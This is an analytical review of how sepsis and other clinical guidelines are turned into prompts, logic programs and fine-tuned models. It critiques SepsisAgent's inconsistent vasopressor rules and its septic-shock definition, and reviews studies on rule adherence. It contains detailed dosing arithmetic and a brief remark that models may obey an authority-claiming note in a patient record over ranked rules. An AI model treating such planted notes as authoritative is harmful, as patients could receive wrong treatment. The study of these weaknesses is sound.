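A man who is 170 cm tall and weighs 130 kg has a BMI of 45. A common formula puts a man's ideal weight at 50 kg plus 0.91 kg for every centimetre above 152.4 cm, so his is about 66 kg. Adjusted weight adds 40% of the difference between actual and ideal weight to ideal weight, which gives 66 + 0.4 × (130 − 66) = 91.6 kg.

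| Weight used | Kilograms | Dose at 30 mL/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 130 | 3,900 mL |
| Adjusted | 91.6 | about 2,750 mL |
| Ideal | 66 | about 1,980 mL |

The remark rules out 3,900 mL as the calculated dose but allows either of the other two, which differ by about 770 mL. A doctor can choose between them by looking at the patient, but a program needs one formula. If two hospitals choose different formulas, their systems will recommend different doses for the same man, and both will be following the guideline.

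The cut-off at a BMI of 30 also creates a sudden change in dose. A man who is 170 cm tall reaches that BMI at 86.7 kg. If he weighs 86 kg, the program uses his actual weight and calculates 2,580 mL. If he weighs 87 kg, it uses adjusted weight and calculates about 2,230 mL, which is 350 mL less. If it used ideal weight instead, the dose would drop by 600 mL. The difference may not matter much medically, but a small weighing error can change whether a recommendation counts as compliant.

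SepsisAgent couldn't apply the remark in any case, because BMI and ideal weight both require height, which isn't among Wu and colleagues' 42 variables. The variables do include weight, but their example prompt omits it, though it gives the patient's age, sex and a score for existing illnesses. The missing data may be why they replaced the dose with a level. If so, they should have dropped the rule or added the data, since the level doesn't preserve what the panel advised.

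### Three versions of the vasopressor rule

The vasopressor rule appears three times in Wu and colleagues' paper, each with a different verb. The table shows how each version and the 2026 guideline would apply to a 70-year-old who has had 2.1 litres of fluid and has a MAP of 63 on low-dose norepinephrine.

| Where the wording appears | When it applies | What it requires | Result for this patient |
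|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to GPT-4.1 for writing training examples | MAP below 65 despite "prior" fluid | vasopressors "MUST be initiated or increased" | the dose has to go up |
| List of guideline rules beside the adherence measure | MAP still below 65 after "adequate" fluid | vasopressors "should be initiated" | already satisfied |
| Prompt for SepsisAgent | MAP still below 65 after "adequate" fluid | vasopressor support "should be considered" | any dose is acceptable |
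| 2026 guideline | low blood pressure persists after initial fluid | the panel suggests vasopressors, then a MAP of 60–65 at this age | the current dose can stay |

The strictest version would raise the dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already at the level the 2026 panel suggests. It also changes "adequate" fluid to "prior" fluid. Read literally, "prior" includes 50 mL given an hour ago, so the rule would require a vasopressor for a patient who has had almost no fluid.

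The mildest version appears under a heading that requires strict adherence, but no prescription can violate it, because a model that considers a vasopressor and decides against it has still followed the prompt. A program therefore can't use it to check prescriptions. The wording is closer to the guideline than "MUST" is, because the panel's advice on the order of treatments is only conditional.

These differences also make the system's results harder to interpret. If the finished model leaves a patient with a MAP of 63 untreated, it has departed from its training instructions but complied with its prompt. Whether it has followed the listed rule depends on what "adequate" means, and Wu and colleagues don't give a number for that in any of the three places.

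Part of the trouble comes from using one rule for both starting and adjusting a vasopressor, which the guideline treats separately. Clinicians adjust the dose to keep MAP within a range, such as 60 to 70 in younger adults. The decision to start a vasopressor depends on whether low blood pressure has persisted after fluid, but the panel doesn't specify how many minutes it must persist.

A rule for starting norepinephrine could cover adults with sepsis who are not on a vasopressor, have received at least 30 mL/kg of crystalloid since resuscitation began, and have had two mean arterial pressure readings below 65 mmHg, taken 15 minutes apart. For these patients, the recommendation must include norepinephrine unless a clinician has recorded a reason against it. If the latest reading is more than 30 minutes old, the system requests a new one before it recommends a dose.

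Only some of this rule comes from the panel, which strongly recommends norepinephrine over dopamine and epinephrine as the first vasopressor, and a MAP target of 65. According to SCCM, the panel also gives separate advice for patients whose hypoperfusion persists after 30 mL/kg, so that dose is a reasonable meaning for "adequate". The builder has to supply the second reading, the 15 minutes and the 30 minutes, and clinicians need to approve these as local choices. The rule would also need another branch for unstable shock, because the panel accepts that a doctor may then start both treatments at once.

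### A definition that excludes treated patients

The most serious mismatch is in SepsisAgent's definition of septic shock. According to the prompt, a patient is in septic shock "ONLY if ALL three conditions" hold: the patient is currently on a vasopressor, MAP is below 65, and lactate is above 2 mmol/L. The Sepsis-3 criteria also include a vasopressor and lactate above 2 mmol/L, but they use 65 as the MAP that the vasopressor has to maintain.

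Suppose a patient with sepsis has had adequate fluid and has a lactate of 4. The patient's MAP is 70 on norepinephrine and would drop below 65 without it. This patient is in septic shock under Sepsis-3, but not under SepsisAgent's definition, because the norepinephrine is keeping MAP above 65. Under SepsisAgent's definition, the patient would enter septic shock if MAP fell to 64 and would no longer be in shock if a nurse raised the dose and MAP returned to 66.

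The mistake also affects the blood pressure target. SepsisAgent's prompt sets an initial MAP target of 65, rather than a higher one, "for patients with septic shock on vasopressors". But by the prompt's definition, every patient in septic shock has a MAP below 65. If norepinephrine has raised a patient's MAP to 88, that patient doesn't count as being in septic shock, so the target doesn't apply, although such patients are the ones it would protect from too much vasopressor.

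Wu and colleagues also used the definition to create SepsisAgent's training examples, instructing GPT-4.1 to check each patient against it in its written reasoning. Unless somebody corrected the results, SepsisAgent was therefore trained on reasoning in which a patient whose blood pressure responds to norepinephrine is out of shock.

Deleting the condition that MAP is below 65 would fix most of this. Sepsis-3 covers patients who need a vasopressor to maintain their blood pressure, but a program can check only whether they are receiving one. It would miss a patient with a MAP of 50 after plenty of fluid who needs the drug but hasn't started it, and could wrongly include a patient with a MAP of 90 on a very small dose who may no longer need it. The program can't measure what the pressure would be without the drug, so it will make some errors of both kinds unless it asks a clinician.

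The program can also find all three conditions met even if they were never present at the same time, because SepsisAgent's data contain the highest vasopressor rate, the average MAP and the last lactate for each four-hour block. For example, a patient might receive norepinephrine for only the first 30 minutes, have a low MAP for the rest of the block, and have a raised lactate result from that morning.

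### Letting a language model do the translation

Converting a guideline by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) converted English guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into logic programs. A logic program is a list of rules, each with a conclusion and the conditions for reaching it. The language model helps write the rules, and separate software, called a solver, applies them to the facts about a patient to work out which conclusions follow.

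Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, converted the guideline into rules in three steps. It first listed the guideline's medical terms, such as symptoms and scans. It then defined the relationships it needed, such as a patient having a symptom or a doctor offering a scan. Finally, it wrote the rules using only those terms and relationships. The prompt for each step included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guideline. Without examples, the model failed to produce valid code.

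Three clinicians independently checked each rule against the original text. They saw the guideline's sentence, the code and a plain-English version of the code side by side, so they didn't need to be programmers. For the pancreatic guideline, the three-step method did better than asking the model to write the code in one step. For lung cancer, average accuracy was 54.8% with three steps and 58.2% with one, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Even with a capable model, almost half of the lung cancer translations needed correction, though newer models may do better.

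Most errors were omissions. For example, the model dropped the word "urgent" from a recommendation, or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without saying for what. The model rarely invented content. In the pancreatic guideline, the clinicians found one case, where the model replaced an ordinary CT scan with the specialized pancreatic CT mentioned in nearby sentences.

People make such errors too. One of the six worked examples in the prompt converts "aged 60 and over" into code for patients older than 60, which would exclude someone who is exactly 60. When the model translated the same recommendation, it got the age right.

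Gupta and colleagues then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 short patient descriptions written by cancer specialists. The language model extracted the facts from each description, and the solver produced the recommendations. Precision, the share of the system's recommendations that were correct, was 0.894. Recall, the share of the correct recommendations that the system found, was 0.766. F1, which combines the two, was 0.825.

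Their results for individual patients are less reassuring. The system found 59 of the 77 recommendations it should have made and added seven wrong ones. It produced exactly the right set for only six of the 20 patients, and 12 patients were missing at least one recommendation. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the extraction of facts from the descriptions rather than to the rules. A hospital that fed the solver directly from its database might avoid some of these errors, but it would have the data problems described above. The 20 patients also used only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were not tested.

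The method performed worst on rules that involve several steps over time. For example, one recommendation is to offer a pancreatic CT scan before draining the bile duct. The model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action, so the program couldn't specify which comes first. Sepsis treatment depends heavily on this kind of rule. Patients should get fluid within three hours, then vasopressors if low blood pressure persists, then another lactate measurement. An automatic translation of the sepsis guideline would probably fail in the same places where SepsisAgent's rules already go wrong.

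Another weakness is that solvers of this type treat any fact that nobody has entered as false. If a rule requires a raised lactate and there is no result, the rule doesn't apply. But if a rule requires that the patient is *not* on a vasopressor and the infusion pump has failed to send its data, the rule does apply, and the program may recommend starting a drug that is already running. An exception for heart failure never takes effect if nobody has recorded the heart failure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that real use would need clinician oversight and a way to distinguish "absent" from "unknown". Making this distinction would also be safer than SepsisAgent's way of filling gaps.

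The three-step method left fewer recommendations untranslated than the one-step method. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage, arguing that a partly wrong rule is easier to correct than a missing rule is to write. That is true while someone is reviewing the rules, but once the system is running, a missing rule may be a smaller problem than a partly wrong one, because a clinician who knows that the system has no fluid rule will think about fluid. SepsisAgent's fluid rule, by contrast, looks complete, and its adherence records would show no violation after a dose of 50 mL.

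Gupta and colleagues also suggest that guideline authors could use automatic translation while writing, to find recommendations too vague to convert. For the sepsis guideline, a translator that stopped to ask for clarification would be more useful than one that always produced valid code. Such a translator could easily turn "adjusted or ideal body weight" into code that runs, but the code would use one of the two weights even if no clinician had chosen it.

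## Putting the rules in the prompt

The quickest way to use an exact written rule is to add it to the prompt. The builder can paste in the whole guideline, have a search program pick out passages for each patient, or write a short numbered list or a decision tree. The builder also decides where in the prompt the rules go, whether to add worked examples, and whether the model must name the rule it applied.

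### Whole guideline or short excerpt

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google, 2026) compared several of these options using BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that gives clinicians guideline-based advice on each condition. A language model turned the work's entries into 3,200 patient cases with reference answers. Seven Gemini models then wrote management plans, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of the seven, graded them. A plan counted as adherent if it matched the reference answer or chose a clinically acceptable alternative. The table shows results for the weakest and strongest models.

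| Text added to the patient's case | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Up to five full entries, chosen by the model | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts from up to five entries, chosen by the model | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right entry in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The right excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Giving the stronger model the right excerpt instead of the right full entry halved its error rate, from 7.6% to 3.8%. The weaker model with the right excerpt also made fewer errors than the stronger model with no text. For treatment questions, the excerpt was a decision tree with branches for severity, other illnesses and the response to earlier treatment.

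The comparison probably makes the excerpts look better than they are, because Bergamaschi and colleagues generated the cases from the same structured records that served as excerpts. The excerpt was therefore the text closest to the answer key. An excerpt can also leave out something the patient needs. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model received only the section on investigations. It ordered every scan but missed the antibiotics, which were in the treatment section.

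Results from lung cancer are similar, though. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model either the one guideline section that fitted the patient or all nine sections. Agreement between the model's treatment plan and the clinician's was 65.5 on a 100-point scale with the one section and 49.8 with all nine.

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with prompts that each contained a full guideline and a patient description written so that the guideline led to only one outcome. GPT-5.4 reached that outcome in 63% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75%. These figures are far below Google's 92%, but the two studies used different models, texts and scoring. Scoring alone can shift the numbers a lot. For Qwen3-8B on the same 7,458 cases, Chen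 and colleagues report 61% accuracy, while Lu and colleagues report 83% agreement. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than the absolute percentages.

Finding the relevant sentence was probably not the models' main difficulty. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for facts buried in an invented encyclopedia. At lengths up to about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), they answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues accepted models that could hold as few as 40,000 tokens, so most of their guidelines were presumably shorter than that. Besides finding the right sentence, a model following a guideline must work out which of several similar recommendations fits the patient.

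### Letting a program find the passage

A hospital with hundreds of guidelines can't put them all in a prompt, so it needs retrieval, in which software selects text for each case. In the Google study, the model chose up to five entries from a list of 354 titles. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right entry in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of cases that asked for a diagnosis. A sepsis dosing system starts with the diagnosis, so it can find the guideline easily, but it still has to find the right recommendation within it.

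Retrieving more text only partly helps, because the model must then pick out the right entry from the extra ones. Adherence was 87.0% when the model could retrieve only one entry and hardly improved once it could retrieve more than three.

Poor retrieval can be worse than none. Lu and colleagues found that retrieved passages lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions based on guideline decision trees, from 68.8% to 51.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.7% to 54.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Simple design choices can make retrieval worse. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a baseline retrieval system that selected the three best-matching passages and cut each one to 700 characters, or roughly a hundred words. This could keep the sepsis guideline's 30 mL/kg of fluid but lose the remark about adjusting the dose to the patient.

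*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for querying NICE guidelines, which has the most favourable figures for retrieval. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a different medical AI system, reports that the NICE system's answers were 99.5% faithful and that it reduced unsafe responses by 67%. Faithfulness usually means that the retrieved text supports the statements in the answer, so an answer can be faithful even when the retrieved passage is about the wrong group of patients.

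### SepsisAgent's prompt experiment

SepsisAgent states its rules in a short numbered list. Before training their own model, Wu and colleagues tested how such rules affect three general-purpose models. Each model recommended treatment for the same 725 episodes under three conditions: with no help, with SepsisAgent's patient simulator, and with the simulator plus a concise set of guideline rules. The table shows the adherence rates.

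| Model | No help | Simulator | Simulator and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.59% | 84.05% | 94.00% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.43% | 93.62% | 95.16% |
| o3 | 90.55% | 92.08% | 96.91% |

The doctors' recorded treatments scored 94.76% by the same measure. Adding the rules to the simulator raised adherence for every model, by 10.0 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini, 1.5 for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.8 for o3. Some gain is unsurprising, since the prompt contained the kind of rules used for scoring.

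Wu and colleagues did not test the rules without the simulator, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown. This matters most for Gemini-3-Flash, which scored highest, at 96.43%, with neither. Adding the simulator lowered its score by 2.8 points, and then adding the rules recovered about half of that. The rules alone might have raised its score above 96.43%, or they might have added nothing. The paper also reports no margin of error for these rates, and Gemini's 1.3-point gap between neither and both is small enough that a repeat might reverse it.

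A simulator's predictions can give the model a reason to act against a rule. Wu and colleagues found that untrained models tended to pursue a quick predicted rise in blood pressure and overlook the longer-term risks of heavy dosing. The predictions can also be inconsistent. In one printed example, the simulator predicts a blood pressure of 104.8 over 38.8 and a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 80.7, but the usual approximation, the lower figure plus a third of the difference, gives a MAP of about 61. The vasopressor threshold is 65, so the patient is above or below it depending on whether the model uses the predicted MAP or calculates it from the blood pressure.

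Giving Gemini-3-Flash the simulator and rules slightly lowered its adherence compared with no help, but made extreme dosing errors less common. Its rate of extreme overdosing (a high vasopressor dose despite a MAP above 95) fell from 2.58% to 1.16%, and extreme underdosing fell from 1.19% to 0.78%.

### Rules, examples and reasoning in a lung-cancer test

Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what a prompt can achieve. The model had to assign a lung-cancer patient to one of nine guideline scenarios, such as operable disease or a first treatment for cancer that has spread. Every version of the prompt included the same structured facts about the patient and the correct cancer stage, so the model only had to apply the scenarios' entry conditions, not interpret a medical record.

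| Method | All patients | Cancer has not spread | Cancer has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the scenarios only | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Entry rules added | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Five attempts combined | 36.1% | 58.2% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary code | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The percentages show how often the method chose the exact scenario that matched the clinician's plan. Writing out the entry rules helped a great deal, but only for patients whose cancer had spread. None of Lu and colleagues' later additions improved the overall percentage.

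Step-by-step reasoning did help on a looser measure, which counts a choice as correct if it falls in the right group of scenarios. That score rose from 75.2% to 94.2%, the same as the code's. The model could find the right part of the guideline but then often took the wrong branch, and the branch determines the treatment.

The worked examples clearly did harm, even though Lu and colleagues had labelled them with the code's decisions. The model may have matched each new patient to the most similar-looking example instead of checking the conditions in order. Worked examples can still help show a model what form its output should take, as in Gupta and colleagues' guideline translations.

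The code's 79.9% measures agreement with clinicians rather than rule-following, since code applies its rules every time. The disagreements could come from clinicians who departed from the guideline, errors in the patient facts, or the keyword program that sorted the clinicians' plans into scenarios. The 20-point gap between the code and the best prompt is more informative, because both had the same information.

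Across the paper, Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are all small models. They don't name the model behind this comparison, but it builds on an earlier experiment whose figures match Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A leading model from late 2026 would probably do much better, so the test is best read as a warning about small models that a hospital might run on its own computers.

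### Asking the model to name its rule

A builder can require the model to state which rule it applied and which patient values triggered it. This makes a recommendation easier to check. If the model cites the vasopressor rule and a MAP of 58, a clinician or a program can look up whether the MAP was 58.

The rule a model states may still not be the reason for its recommendation. Wu and colleagues print SepsisAgent's response to the case of the 76-year-old man from the previous section. The early fluid rule required only "low" fluid, but the model prescribed "very high". Its explanation mentions the need for early fluid, but it chose that level because the simulator predicted the best lactate and blood pressure there. Citing the fluid rule would have been accurate but would have explained very little about why the model chose that dose.

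Longer reasoning doesn't reliably bring a model's steps closer to the guideline's. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of them trained to reason at length before answering. Both reached the right outcome in 63% of cases, but the reasoning version's stated steps matched the guideline's less well, with a mismatch score of 50, compared with 34 for the other version.

Requiring a fixed answer format can also lower accuracy. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how models handle many instructions, reports that a formatting requirement cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In the lung-cancer test, requiring a fixed format lowered exact agreement to 12.0%, though that version also left out the written reasoning. It seems safer to let the model reason freely before it gives the rule and the dose in a fixed format.

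### How many rules, and where they go

Eliav also measured how well models follow rules as the number of rules grows. Five models wrote short essays subject to 10 to 160 rules, such as word limits and required or forbidden words, and a program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, it never followed them all, and the other four models followed them all in at most 2% of attempts.

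Some decline is expected because more rules give more chances to fail. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 93.8% of essays without breaking any. If it had broken each rule independently and at the same rate with 80 rules, about 60% of its essays would have been perfect (0.938 to the eighth power is 0.60). The actual share was lower, so adding rules made the average rule harder to follow.

One reason is that rules interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflict between instructions explains an important part of the decline. Correcting the model's answer afterward raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions, but only up to 4 with ten. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested code style rules and reports an extreme case. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, followed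 a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others.

These results don't transfer directly to a guideline, because every essay had to satisfy all its rules, whereas the 129 statements in the 2026 sepsis guideline don't all apply to one patient at once. A guideline rule also requires the model to judge whether it applies, which an essay rule doesn't. SepsisAgent has five protocols, far fewer than the numbers of rules at which Eliav's models collapsed, but a builder who pasted in the whole guideline would exceed those numbers. Ordinary code could keep the list short by including only rules that might apply now, for example by dropping the early fluid rule once its time window has closed.

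Eliav found no format that worked best for every model. Lists, plain lines, prose and tables gave similar results in most cases, but with 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's adherence was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain lines, and 15.0 points lower with a table. The best position for the rules also varied by model. Rules can go either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the system, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A hospital has to test the layout on its own model, and retest it after changing models.

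The distance between the rules and the model's answer may matter more in intensive care, where one conversation can cover days of treatment. In Wu and colleagues' example, the rules come before the first set of measurements, and the update four hours later opens with new readings. Unless the rules are repeated, about a dozen sets of measurements and many simulations separate them from the last decision of a typical episode. *Instruction Capacity* reports that compliance with a single constraint falls by more than 11% between the first and last turn of a conversation, and by more than 38% when there are several constraints. It also reports that repeating the instruction at the end of a heavily loaded prompt often restores compliance to 90% or more. Repeating five short rules with every update would add very little text.

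Firm wording has less evidence behind it. Wu and colleagues did not compare "MANDATORY" with a milder word, so their results can't show whether the capitals matter. Placing a rule in the system prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it over a conflicting instruction. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites research in which models responded more to signs of authority and expertise than to the formal ranking of instructions. A model might therefore follow a note in the patient's record that begins "as the senior consultant" over a rule that the hospital had ranked above it.

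### Why models break rules they have been given

Some errors occur before the model applies any rule. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, the record reported cancer in one of two lymph nodes near the lung. A comparison system read the nodes as cancer-free and assigned too low a stage, so even if it had then followed every rule correctly, it would have been using the wrong facts.

In other cases the model has the right value and the right threshold but gives more weight to other details of the case. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a woman whose blood counts were still worsening 72 hours after a caesarean. The guideline text in the prompt said that a decline beyond 72 hours rules out an uncomplicated form of HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to leukaemia. The model diagnosed a pregnancy-related condition anyway and never mentioned leukaemia. A sepsis model could make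 a similar mistake with a patient who is alert and talking but has a MAP of 58.

Longer text makes such errors more common. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had the excerpt, 0.8% of its plans failed because it misapplied a threshold, patient group or contraindication, compared with 2.0% when it had the full entry. (Gemini sorted the errors itself and no clinicians checked them, so the categories are rough.) One patient had back pain with weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate scan. The model usually ordered the scan when it had the excerpt, but with the full entry it usually applied the general advice not to scan back pain in the first six weeks. Applying a general rule where an exception holds is a particular danger with guidelines that put their qualifications in separate remarks.

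Models also soften requirements. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in about 1% of plans with the excerpt and 1.6% with the full entry. It either postponed something the guideline required immediately, often by making it conditional on the patient getting worse, or treated an urgent case as routine. SepsisAgent can't hedge its prescription in this way because it has to pick a dose level at every step, though it can still pick "none".

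The last cause is conflict with what the model learned in training. Models can recognise much guideline content without applying it. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), every model recognised at least 71% of the recommendations that came up in conversations, but none followed more than 63%, the rate for GPT-5. What a model has learned may also be out of date or come from another country. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases around recent guideline changes, such as a lower risk threshold for starting blood pressure drugs. Without any guideline text, an average of 70.9% of the seven models' plans passed, and the models often gave outdated advice. Putting the updated text in the prompt raised the pass rate by 15 points, but about one plan in seven still failed.

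This error is likely with the sepsis guideline's new, lower MAP range for older patients, because models have learned from years of text that gave 65 mm Hg as the target for adults of any age. It might help to state the patient's age next to the rule and say explicitly that the new range replaces the old target.

Models also readily follow a prompt that is wrong. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the superseded edition of a guideline, all seven models scored well below their results with no guideline. A hospital that leaves an old threshold in its prompt can therefore get worse advice than one that wrote no rule.

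## Training the rules into the model

A model given a rule only in its prompt has to infer how to apply it from a description. Fine-tuning instead trains the model on examples of the rule being applied, adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it reproduces those examples.

Training a model on the guideline's own text, the simplest option, doesn't seem to work. In the work on *MedGuideX*, a medical model trained on guideline rules, training on raw guideline text alone made the starting model worse. Developers have had more success with examples that apply a rule to a particular patient.

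### Worked examples of the sepsis definition

In *Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to score intensive-care patients. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered the SOFA score and the Sepsis-3 definition that depends on it. An expanded 2026 version adds SAPS-II, which uses age and the worst measurements of a 24-hour period to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. They call all three guidelines, but none recommends a treatment, and each is a complete procedure with numerical thresholds, so the model never has to interpret a phrase like "adequate fluid".

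To make an example, Staniek and colleagues wrote out a day of a patient's measurements as text. An ordinary program calculated the scores, and a template (a fixed paragraph with blanks for the numbers) turned the calculation into sentences. In one printed example, a 75-year-old man has a lowest MAP of 55.3 and no vasopressors, which gives one point for circulation. The text goes through the other five organ systems the same way and reaches a total of 5.

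The example then repeats the calculation for the next day. The man's urine output drops from 1,095 to 150 mL, which adds four points for the kidneys and raises the total to 9. Because the score has risen by at least two points and his doctors suspect an infection, the example concludes that he will develop sepsis. The next day's values come from the hospital record during training, but the model has to forecast them for a new patient.

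Staniek and colleagues trained on 15,000 of these examples and tested on 3,000 other cases. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One training run for the later version took 60 hours on a single graphics processor, so a hospital could afford to repeat it.

### Correct reasoning from wrong numbers

Staniek and colleagues scored the model's reasoning in two ways. Derivation correctness measures whether each conclusion follows from the numbers the model has stated. Value correctness measures whether those numbers are within 5% of the values in the patient's record. Suppose a patient's lowest MAP was 58 without vasopressors, but the model writes 75 and gives no points for circulation. The derivation is correct because a MAP of 75 scores zero, but the value is wrong, so the circulation score is one point too low.

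The table compares the fine-tuned model with models that received the SOFA table and one worked example in a prompt.

| Model | Circulation score follows from the stated numbers | Lowest MAP of the first day is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 51.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 69.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted (2026 version) | 82.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 99.8% | 99.3% |

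The fine-tuned model's derivations were at least 96% correct for every organ system. A model could get the second day's scores right just by copying the first day's. Staniek and colleagues therefore also supplied the correct reasoning up to the last measurement, and the model still made almost no mistakes in finishing it.

Medical training without worked applications didn't have this effect. Me-LLaMA, a model of the same size trained on medical texts that include the definitions, derived the circulation score correctly 25.8% of the time. HuatuoGPT-o1, trained to reason about medicine, miscounted a rise in score from 4 to 6 as one point. It gave the correct threshold for sepsis, a rise of two points, but predicted sepsis anyway because doctors suspected an infection.

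The comparison is lopsided, though, as Staniek and colleagues acknowledge, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 15,000 examples and the prompted models were given one. The fine-tuned model learned conventions from its examples that the prompt doesn't state. For instance, Staniek and colleagues calculated MAP from the upper and lower blood pressure readings, so a model has to do the same for a whole day of readings and find the lowest result, but the prompt doesn't include the formula.

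The way missing results are recorded is another unstated convention. One worked example in the 2026 version lists a blood oxygen pressure of 770 mmHg, which is above normal atmospheric pressure and is presumably a stand-in for a test nobody did. Similar stand-ins may explain why the prompted models gave the right bilirubin (a liver measurement) for fewer than a third of patients, while the fine-tuned model gave it for 99.9%.

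The SAPS-II prompt also contradicts itself. Its list of age bands gives a 70-year-old 16 points, but its worked example gives 15. Some of the prompted models' errors in calculating SAPS-II may therefore come from the prompt.

Staniek and colleagues showed that a small model can learn a complete scoring procedure almost perfectly, including details nobody wrote down as rules. Their results don't establish that fine-tuning works better than a careful prompt that includes the formulas and conventions. The study used a single database, and Staniek and colleagues don't claim that its results extend to guidelines in general.

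### A well-learned rule that differs from Sepsis-3

The derivation scores compare the model with the rule in the template, which differs slightly from the Sepsis-3 rule. Staniek and colleagues label a patient as septic if the patient has a suspected infection and the SOFA score rises by two or more points from the first day to the second. Sepsis-3 measures the rise from the patient's usual score, normally taken as zero.

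In the worked example in their prompt, a 63-year-old man with a suspected infection scores 6 on the first day and 5 on the second. The answer given is that he will not develop sepsis, because his score hasn't risen. Under Sepsis-3, he already has sepsis on the first day unless his usual score is above 4, yet a model that reproduces the example's answer gets full marks for derivation.

The lung score has a similar problem. It depends on the ratio of the oxygen pressure in the blood to the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a lower ratio is worse. The template divides the day's lowest pressure by the day's lowest oxygen share, even though the two may come from different times. For example, a ventilated patient might need 40% oxygen in the morning and have a pressure of 60 on 100% oxygen by night. The true ratio at night is 60, which scores four points, but the template gives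 150, which scores three.

The developers could easily correct both errors in the program that generates the examples, but they would then have to retrain the model. Until they did, the model would apply the old rules with the same near-perfect consistency.

### Following the rule doesn't improve the forecast

Learning the rule also didn't help the model predict the next day's measurements. The fine-tuned model forecast the next day's lowest MAP to within 5% in only 27.4% of cases and identified 26% of the patients who went on to meet the sepsis label. Connecting the language model to a separate forecasting network raised its F1 for sepsis from 0.254 to 0.309.

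In the 2026 version, Staniek and colleagues trained a similar network to predict the label without any reasoning, and it got an F1 of 0.277. XGBoost, an older machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.332 using summary measurements they prepared for it. The step-by-step reasoning makes the prediction easier to check but didn't make it more accurate. A clinician who reads six correct derivations could easily miss that they rest on an inaccurate prediction of tomorrow's blood pressure.

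Another group fine-tuned the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to predict which sepsis patients would die in hospital. The patient records were annotated with guideline advice, such as a note to start a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg. The annotations raised the model's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, from 0.801 to 0.852. An older method that didn't use the annotations scored 0.850. The researchers measured only prediction, so the higher AUC doesn't show that the model would recommend a vasopressor when the rule requires one.

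### Learning exceptions

Staniek and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn exceptions from examples. In the first version, they randomly gave some patients diagnosis codes for existing illnesses affecting five organ systems. If a patient had a code for chronic kidney disease, for example, the training text did not count the kidney score. The exceptions changed the total score in 40% to 45% of cases, and the model derived the totals correctly every time.

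The model did equally well with codes it hadn't seen in training, but these were closely related to those it had. For the kidneys, it was trained on codes N18.9 and N28 and tested on N19. The exception was also always to leave out one organ's score. A treatment exception such as "give less fluid if the heart is failing, and reassess after each 500 mL" would require much more of the model.

Staniek and colleagues call the scenario hypothetical, and these exceptions were a test of learning, not medical advice. The kidney exception could harm real patients. If the 75-year-old man whose urine output fell to 150 mL had a kidney disease code, the text's conclusion would change from "will develop sepsis" to "will not", because the exception excludes his kidneys. The actual Sepsis-3 criteria would still count a sudden kidney failure in someone who already had kidney disease.

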